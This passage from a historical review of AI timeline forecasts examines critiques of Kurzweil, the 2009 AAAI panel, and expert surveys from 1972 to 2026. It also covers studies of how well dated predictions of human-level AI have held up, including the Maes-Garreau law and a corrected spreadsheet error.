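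Nobody else replied to Kurzweil with such a direct test. The worm's wiring diagram was complete, and by his reasoning a complete scan should have led quickly to a model. He could answer that the diagram leaves out the strengths of the connections, which the robots in the capillaries would also measure. He also wanted to reproduce what each brain region does, as researchers had done for parts of the hearing system, rather than simulate every neuron. A region's task may be simpler than its wiring. But people would have to work out what each region does, which brings back Holland's complaint about theory. AI Impacts identified this as the main dispute between Kurzweil and critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who did not share his view that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

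The objection applied only to Kurzweil's forecast, which relied on copying the brain, and not to other routes to human-level AI. Goertzel had always thought copying the brain unnecessary, and Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence could produce human-level AI sooner. Koch and Tononi proposed a test in which a machine looks at a photograph of a shop robbery and explains what is going on, and they wrote that no program came close to passing it. Programs that can describe such scenes are now common, and they learned from huge collections of pictures and text without a map of anyone's brain.

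### Centuries or millennia

A few months after the special report, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finished Kurzweil's book and replied on his blog with *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). The reply was unusually sympathetic. Aaronson found Kurzweil humane and sometimes wise, agreed that defeating death would be good, and saw nothing in physics to rule the singularity out, but he did not believe it would happen by 2045, or even by 2300.

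His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where people often state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to ask which easier question they would have to answer first. AI had many such questions, all unanswered, so he could not usefully estimate how far away the final goal was. He added that the further off a goal is, the likelier people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He had also programmed robots to play football at Cornell, which taught him a great deal about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. Pressed to guess, he said that reaching human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

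Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He agreed that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but thought Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He argued that a problem always feels very hard to people who don't know how to solve it. Powered flight, he said, looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five.

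This is the best reply to Aaronson, and it is more consistent with his first argument than his own guess is, because if nobody can see how far away the summit is, nobody can know that it is millennia away. But the reply also counts against Yudkowsky's own forecast from 2001, when he was 90 per cent sure of a singularity by 2020. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, added that he could think of hardly any goals that people had reached through steady work over many centuries, and none that had taken millennia.

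Another commenter objected that Kurzweil had described exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, and then announced a singularity. Aaronson defended him, suggesting that growth happens in a series of explosions and that the time they take is itself shrinking exponentially, which might lead to a literal singularity. Growth does reach infinity if each explosion takes, say, half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's four-year sum. But if the time they take halves every ten calendar years, growth is only double exponential and stays finite. Kurzweil's appendix describes this second kind of growth, so the commenter was right that it never reaches infinity, but Kurzweil had never claimed that it did.

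Aaronson later changed his emphasis. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that when he argued with several sceptics about the language model GPT-3, they were more impressed by its blunders and he was more impressed by its abilities.

### One general mind or many specialists

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with friends in the singularity movement, objected to the goal itself in 2011, doubting that "general" intelligence was a useful idea. Machines had been taking over pieces of human intelligence for centuries, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each piece had its own period of exponential growth. Because modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, he expected AI to keep arriving as a collection of narrow machines, each able to do only one thing well. Even if someone built a general intelligence, the specialised machines "would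 soundly beat it in the marketplace". The writer Kevin Kelly had similarly predicted at Stanford in 2000 that machine intelligence would fill many small niches, as the calculator had, without replacing people altogether.

Szabo also had technical reasons to expect slow gains rather than runaway improvement. Programs that learn by simulated evolution need a way to test candidate solutions. They had done well with electric circuits, which computers can simulate accurately, but badly with most of the real world because computers can't simulate it well enough. He expected the programs to improve only as the simulations did.

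This was a bigger problem for the amateurs than for Kurzweil. Kurzweil mostly predicted that machines would be able to do what people can, and a large enough collection of specialized programs might come close to that. Goertzel and Yudkowsky were relying on a single general program. Webmind's history seemed to confirm the problem, since its narrow products found a few buyers while the general engine never worked.

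But the comparison with the marketplace leaves out the work of human generalists, who decide which specialised machine to use and combine the results. A general program could do that job and, like people, use a calculator for the arithmetic, so it would not have to beat the specialists at their own tasks. One of Szabo's readers said that a machine able to do whatever an average person can do through a computer would change the economy, whether or not anyone called it general. Another observed that Google already wanted to answer any question a customer might ask, so the market did reward breadth. Language models have since weakened Szabo's case considerably, because the same program can translate, write software and do mathematics.

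Szabo also thought that every growth curve eventually flattens because information processing needs particles. Since nobody can travel faster than light, the number of particles within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. A reader replied that the physical limits are so high that they might as well be infinite. Kurzweil had estimated in his book that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. His singularity needs a total of 10³⁵ calculations per second. The physical limit therefore allows for a singularity in 2045, but this doesn't show that engineers will be anywhere near the limit by then.

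### The AAAI panel

The profession's only organised reply came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. Its president in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future. He led it with Bart Selman, who had taught Aaronson at Cornell. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

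In an interim report that August, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The members thought the public, novelists and futurists paid too much attention to such extreme outcomes and too little to what AI might do in the nearer future.

The panel's judgement carries weight because its members were working specialists, whom Hanson had failed to attract in 1998. But the panel published no detailed argument and no probabilities, which limits that weight. Readers could not tell whether the members thought an explosion was impossible, centuries away or merely unlikely, or whether they had considered Yudkowsky's point that hard problems look equally distant until somebody solves them. The members' scepticism was also directed more at Good's idea of an explosion, which Yudkowsky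 had taken up, than at Kurzweil's forecast, in which machines improve steadily without an explosion.

The panel's members agreed that researchers should develop better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that there would be fewer surprises. Some also wanted more work to define "intelligence explosion" clearly and classify the different forms it might take.

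## What AI researchers said in surveys

The AAAI panel gave no dates, but researchers had occasionally answered questions about dates since 1972. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, which runs the longest series of such surveys. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), she wrote that she knew of no survey that asked about human-level AI between 1972 and the early 2000s. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Goertzel therefore had no recent survey of the profession to consult when they first named their years.

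### The polls of 1972 and 2006

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take to reach a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", which Michie did not define further. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, lists the answers as 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. It labels these figures percentages, but they add up to only 62 and are probably numbers of people. That would fit Grace's remark in 2015 that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong, since 44 of the 62 (71 per cent) answered fifty years or more.

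If the poll took place in 1972, the median answer of fifty years meant 2022. Grace noted that the scientists were not especially optimistic, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that Michie may not have run the poll himself and that he did not explain how the 67 respondents were chosen. Michie thought there was no objective basis for forecasting the subject, so he could only record opinions.

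The 2006 poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the summer workshop there that launched the field. Audience members, who included all the living participants in that workshop, voted on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 chose more than fifty years and 50 chose "never". The median answer was therefore later than 2056.

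AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats two doubts raised by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the renamed Singularity Institute. Many of the voters were probably college students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness.

Another vote that day suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. The audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough "to create machine simulation of human thought". Of 89 voters, 44 (49 per cent) chose a date within fifty years, compared with 19 per cent on the stricter question. Fewer people voted, but even if none of the 34 missing voters had chosen a date within fifty years, the share would still have been 36 per cent. The two answers do not contradict each other, since understanding how to build something is easier than building it. Still, a journalist could have reported either figure as AI researchers'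 view of thinking machines.

### Surveys from the amateurs' own circle

People close to the amateurs ran the next few surveys. In 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked with Goertzel's Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Most of the 888 responses put it within the next half century. Anyone interested enough to find the page could answer, so even 888 responses are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

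In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the second annual AGI conference. The paper forms were not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. Eleven of the 21 were academics, six of them doctoral students, and three led research at independent AI research organisations. The expert sample therefore probably included people this report counts as amateurs.

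The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), producing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human ability. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2030 for third-grade ability, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2020 and 90 per cent by 2075.

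The researchers disagreed about what the milestones required. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing as a person would have to hide its superior abilities. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some also wondered what kind of Turing test the question meant. The organisers told them to imagine an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

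Goertzel's ten-year claim depended on money, but even specialists who shared his goal seem to have thought funding mattered much less than he did. The questionnaire included a scenario with $100 billion in funding, misprinted as $1 billion on some copies, and this moved the predicted dates by only a few years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some feared that huge sums would slow the work down. It adds that their doubts were probably sincere, since they stood to gain most from the money.

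The same article claims that the results agree "in broad terms" with Klein's poll and the one at AI@50. The comparison with Klein's poll is reasonable, but 100 of the 123 voters at AI@50 had said "more than 50 years" or "never". The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concludes more modestly that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the near term.

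Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees at a conference in Oxford in 2011. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "human-level machine intelligence", which they did not define, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Thirty-five people, 41 per cent of those present, replied, and their median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) that a survey of a small, self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

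### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom were the first to put the same questions to both AGI enthusiasts and other AI researchers, in a survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put people off or suggested a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that such a machine would exist, if science continued "without major negative disruption". They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after that.

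| Group | Replies | Median year, 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

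The median AGI attendee expected human-level AI ten years earlier than the median Greek researcher or highly cited author. The AGI attendees made up 42 per cent of the sample, so they strongly influenced the combined result of 2040. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* mistakenly gives 2040 for the highly cited authors as well, apparently by copying the combined row, which hides the difference between the groups.

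The two groups gave almost the same average year, 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the highly cited authors, although their medians differed. The averages differ from the medians because a few very late answers pull an average upwards. The groups disagreed far more about what would happen afterwards. The AGI attendees thought superintelligence within 30 years was nearly certain, but the cited authors gave it even odds. Forty-six per cent of the AGI attendees, but none of the cited authors, chose copying a whole brain, Kurzweil's preferred route, as one of the most promising approaches.

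Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's best-known critics, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of these came from cited authors, and both gave dates earlier than that group's median. This does not suggest that sceptics were staying away, but two answers are too few to tell. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never". Seven people did so for the 50 per cent date and 28 for the 90 per cent date, so the published 90 per cent median of 2075 is too early as a summary of all 170 responses.

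### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had papers at leading machine-learning conferences the year before, rather than polling a conference audience, and 352 replied. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of high-level machine intelligence, which would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

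The 2061 date is eleven years later than the cited authors' 2050, but it is for a much stricter definition. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would match a typical person in most professions, while Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher could consistently give 2050 for the first and 2061 for the second.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey by a separate team. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans could do in 2019. The team also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

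AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 respondents and again a date of about 2060. In October 2023 it got 2,778 replies and a date of 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for the 13-year change, but a different mix of researchers could explain part of it, because AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts counts 461 answers to the question about dates in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

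The latest survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50 per cent date was 2042, which was 18 years away, compared with 45 years away eight years earlier.

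The low response rate is a weakness. In 2023 Grace's team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but such a check can compare people's countries or careers and cannot show whether those who ignored the email held different opinions. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find people. The answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they do not show what researchers think in late 2026.

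AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50 per cent date for this was 2116 in 2023, as ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reported, and 2098 in 2024. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation as well. Yet the 50 per cent date for tasks was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, which is 69 and 56 years earlier than the dates for occupations. The organisers do not know why. Perhaps people picture ordinary office work when they read "task" and a judge or a priest when they read "occupation". Such a large gap within the same survey is a reason to be wary of treating either date as the profession's forecast.

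Some respondents complained about vague questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part, because the questions about human extinction left the AI's capabilities unclear. His complaint did not concern the questions about dates, which had a written definition. Grace replied that it was important to know whether researchers were worried.

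### Forecasting panels and conditional dates

Other organisations ask the same people repeatedly or let forecasters revise their numbers. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of experts, alongside "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. It defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

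The 2050 date is also conditional. It is the median year if most panel members agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who held both opinions would put the overall probability by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and their 50 per cent date would be later. The dates from Müller and Bostrom and from AI Impacts similarly assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A person who expects a major war will therefore give an earlier date in such a survey than the one they actually believe.

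A forecast of what a panel will say can be misread as the probability of an event. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the institute's panel, the institute's report first presented one such forecast as an ordinary probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress matched reality best. An expert might be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

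Respondents give earlier dates when questions are more concrete. The median expert on the panel expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions on general AI, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. In July 2026 it listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second is later partly because that system must also do physical work, such as assembling a complicated model car. These dates are about two decades earlier than the expert panel's 2050, but Metaculus forecasters are self-selected and only have to predict when a system will pass a list of tests.

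In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The poll is small, but it confirms that researchers in the same year can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive because they disagree about what it is.

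### Did AGI attendees know more?

Müller and Bostrom asked AGI attendees and other researchers the same question at about the same time, so the ten-year gap between the two groups' answers cannot come from the wording. In a 2018 survey listed by AI Impacts, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned people at two general AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI meeting. Those at the joint conference again gave earlier dates. The later dates in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 reflect a stricter definition as well as different people.

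Selection could explain the whole gap. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2150 has little reason to attend a conference on how to build it. Suppose a thousand researchers all have the same information, and their guesses are spread evenly between 2020 and 2080, with a median of 2050. If only those who guess a year before 2060 attend AGI conferences, the median guess among attendees will be 2040. These are the same medians as in the survey. AI Impacts likewise thought that the people at AGI-09 were probably "highly selected for being optimistic".

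The attendees may also have known more. Most of them did technical work and had thought about general intelligence for years, while an expert on medical images may never have considered it. The cited authors were older than the average academic, and many had lived through the failed promises of the 1980s, which could have made them wiser or too pessimistic. By 2024 the wider profession's estimate had moved to 2042, very close to what AGI attendees had said in 2009 and 2012, even though it used a stricter definition.

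This is some evidence for the attendees' judgement, but less than it seems. A strong majority at AGI-09, like Goertzel, expected human-level AI to come from designs that integrate several methods, but the profession changed its mind mainly because large neural networks succeeded. Attendees at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 conference, which also attracted enthusiasts, gave 2050, the same as the cited authors, so the two conferences differed from each other as much as AGI-09 differed from the professionals. More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Selection certainly contributed to the gap, but the surveys contain no good evidence that superior knowledge did.

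### The dates side by side

The table compares each person's predicted date with the nearest survey in time. The gap runs from the last year in the person's range to the survey's 50 per cent date, the comparison most favourable to the forecaster. AI@50 did not collect probabilities, so the table uses its middle answer, more than fifty years, and the gaps measured against it are minimums.

Vinge and Yudkowsky were predicting smarter-than-human intelligence, a harder goal than the human-level AI in the surveys, so the gaps between their dates and the researchers' are if anything too small. The dates Goertzel gave up to 2009 depended on funding, which makes the comparison less fair to him, though the people at AGI-09 thought funding would change the date by only a few years. Kurzweil kept his date for human-level AI at 2029, so the gap between him and the researchers narrowed only because their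 estimates changed.

| Person and year | Predicted date | Nearest survey | Survey's 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030, superhuman intelligence | AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | More than 26 years |
| Goertzel, April 2001 | About 2005, human-level AI, if funded | AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | More than 51 years |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | 2005 to 2020, singularity | AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | More than 36 years |
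| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029, human-level AI | AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | More than 27 years |
| Goertzel, 2006 | 2016, "if we really, really try" | AI@50, 2006 | After 2056 | More than 40 years |
| Goertzel, 2009 | 2016, same condition | AGI-09, 2009 | 2040, Turing test | 24 years |
| Goertzel, 2024 | 2027 to 2032, human-level AI | AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | 2047 | 15 years |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029, human-level AI | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2042 | 13 years |

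## How the predictions have been checked

Surveys show what people expect, but not whether earlier predictions came true or why the predictors chose their dates. Several people have tried to find out by collecting public predictions and looking for patterns. One suspected pattern is a link between the date a person predicts and when that person is likely to die.

### Just inside a lifetime

In 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She collected as many public predictions as she could find of when this would be possible, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in a book that the years matched in every case.

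Maes did not keep her data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, who had taken part in the Stanford symposium on spiritual robots, made a new list with a researcher's help and published his conclusions in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. The name also refers to Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. For someone who expects to die in 2060, the point is 2059. He proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall no later than this point.

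Kelly's evidence was much weaker than what Brooks reported. Maes had found that the predicted dates bunched around when the forecasters would reach a particular age. Kelly found only that half of his forecasters expected the singularity before they died, and he assumed they would all live to 100. On that assumption, a forecaster aged forty could name any year in the next sixty and still fit the law. Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can picture before it, whether or not they want to live forever.

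Kelly's list was unreliable. A critic who knew several of the people on it complained that the single year given for each person ranged from misleading to grossly misleading. Kelly gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability across the whole twenty-first century and assigned a good deal of it to later dates. He gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the low end of a range. He listed Minsky under 2070, although Minsky had also said "5 to 500" years. Kelly cited no sources for the dates, and he left out people such as Good and Turing.

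Yudkowsky's 2005 may not have been a forecast. He once explained that it was a target date, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year. If so, treating it as a forecast makes no difference to Kelly's law, since Yudkowsky could expect to be alive in both 2005 and 2020. The mistake about Bostrom does matter, because he put much of his probability on dates later than he could hope to live.

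Two later checks used better data. Armstrong and Sotala, whose study is described below, could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would still have fallen within that ten-year band.

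The other check measured the correlation between age and predicted waiting time. If everyone named the year of their own death at eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a sixty-year-old twenty, and the correlation would be −1. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, but might still hold for events that could directly save a person from death, such as mind uploading or the singularity. Maes and Kelly had asked about these events.

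Kurzweil fits the pattern fairly well, since he will be 81 in 2029. Yudkowsky does not fit it, because at about 22 he thought the singularity would most likely come between 2008 and 2015, when he could have predicted 2050 and still expected to live to see it.

### One date for each prediction

The largest study of such predictions began when Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012).

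To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down. If somebody gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he used that year, and for a poll he used the median answer. If a person predicted only AI slightly below human level, or only a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because there were few predictions of either kind, in about equal numbers.

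Taking the midpoint of a range works well enough for Vinge's 2005 to 2030, which becomes 2017, and Yudkowsky's 2005 to 2020, which becomes 2012. It works less well for the opening of Vinge's abstract, where "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint in 2008 or a deadline of 2023. Armstrong had to decide such cases from context. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but the rule may record them fifty years apart. It would turn McCarthy's "five years, maybe it will take 500 years" into 2254, a date he never suggested.

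In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the data both with and without his own estimates, and asked people to make theirs from the version without his. He pointed out that the list included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions often differed by fifty years. They also found a cluster, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusion was that expert predictions could not be distinguished from non-expert ones, nor current predictions from failed ones.

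The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it seems. A list of failures compiled in 2012 could include only predictions whose dates had passed, so a 1970 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not be on it. Such a list will always consist mostly of predictions with short waiting times.

Their theoretical argument does not depend on the graphs. Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts judge well when they do the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will be built is predicting an event that has never happened before, and may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

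Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people can finish with enough labour and money, such as the yearly improvement of chips, and outsiders estimate it fairly well. Nobody can schedule an insight, and mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecast that extends a hardware curve until it reaches the power of the brain treats AI as grind, so the forecaster has to show that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often omitted this step. Yudkowsky's early essay omits it in predicting 2021, and Goertzel's comparison with the Manhattan Project also depends on it.

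They sensibly advised readers to judge an amateur's argument without knowing who wrote it, since a non-expert has no reputation to make up for a weak premise. Failing that, readers should at least ask whether the argument would seem any better if it came from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury.

### The spreadsheet error

People quoted the headline finding about experts for four years before Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that it was wrong. She had noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of these, "expert authority", had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in the study. The remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts.

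The "expert authority" label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who gave an argument went into the other group. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Goertzel was among the non-experts and Bostrom among the experts. Sotala thought Grace's explanation was probably right, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was based on a mistake.

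Grace did not have time to sort everyone again, but AI Impacts had already divided an edited version of the data into four groups. The medians come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages, which Armstrong replaced his original graphs with, cover all years.

| Group | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
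| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on general intelligence expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers, a somewhat larger gap than Müller and Bostrom found in their survey. Laypeople were the most pessimistic. But the groups are small. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13 per cent of "others" is one person.

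The correction removed the evidence that experts predict no better than laypeople, but it did not show that they predict better. Nobody could measure that in 2012 because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. The predictions still disagreed widely, since that finding did not depend on the labels. They also still clustered, though more loosely, and Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

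Armstrong and Sotala mentioned an unflattering explanation for the cluster of predictions about twenty years away. Such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off to be proved wrong during his career. There is also an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI depends on an insight that could come at any time may reasonably say "about twenty years" in 1990 and again in 2010, just as a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years always has an even chance of decaying within the next twenty years, however long it has already lasted. AI Impacts likewise found weak evidence of a preference for dates around twenty years away, and little evidence that bias causes it.

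Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 was 24 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, and the midpoint of Vinge's range was also 24 years away. Yudkowsky and Goertzel chose nearer dates, which could be checked sooner. In January 2002 Yudkowsky thought 2008 to 2015 most likely, which was six to thirteen years away, and in 2006 Goertzel predicted ten years. Both were running projects to build what they were predicting.

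AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the survey dates were later by roughly a decade. People with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them, so both the statements AI Impacts collected and the cases in this history contain a larger share of early dates than the groups they come from.

### The dated claims as of October 2026

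The table scores the main dated claims by whether the event happened. A forecast counts as failed once its last date has passed.

| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: 1978 | Forecast | Failed |
| Good, 1965: more probable than not by 2000 | Forecast | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: within thirty years | Forecast | Failed in 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993: 2005 to 2030 | Forecast | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: five years with a Manhattan Project | Conditional | Untested |
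| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology by 2010 | Forecast | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: 2020 if others do it without him | Forecast | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: 2005 to 2020, or 2025 without an organised drive | Forecast | Failed |
| Leitl, 2000: most likely soon after 2020, surprised if not by 2050 | Forecast | Open |
| Murray, 2002: the singularity has begun | Description | False when he made it |
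| McKinstry, from 1996: a billion statements make a mind | Conditional, no date | Untested |
| Goertzel, March 2001: self-improving program by 2007 | Forecast | Failed |
| Goertzel, April 2001: first version by spring 2003 if funded | Conditional | Untested |
| Goertzel, 2006 to 2010: seven to ten years of real effort | Conditional | Untested |
| Goertzel, 2024: 2027 to 2032 | Forecast | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Forecast | Open |
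| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | Forecast | Open |

Every forecast that anyone can settle has failed, but this shows very little, because a missed date counts as a failure at once and nobody can confirm a success until the machine exists. The size of the errors and the forecasters' confidence show more. Good's first date was at least 48 years too early. Yudkowsky's preferred years were at least 11 to 18 years too early, and he had put a 90% probability on a period that ended in 2020.

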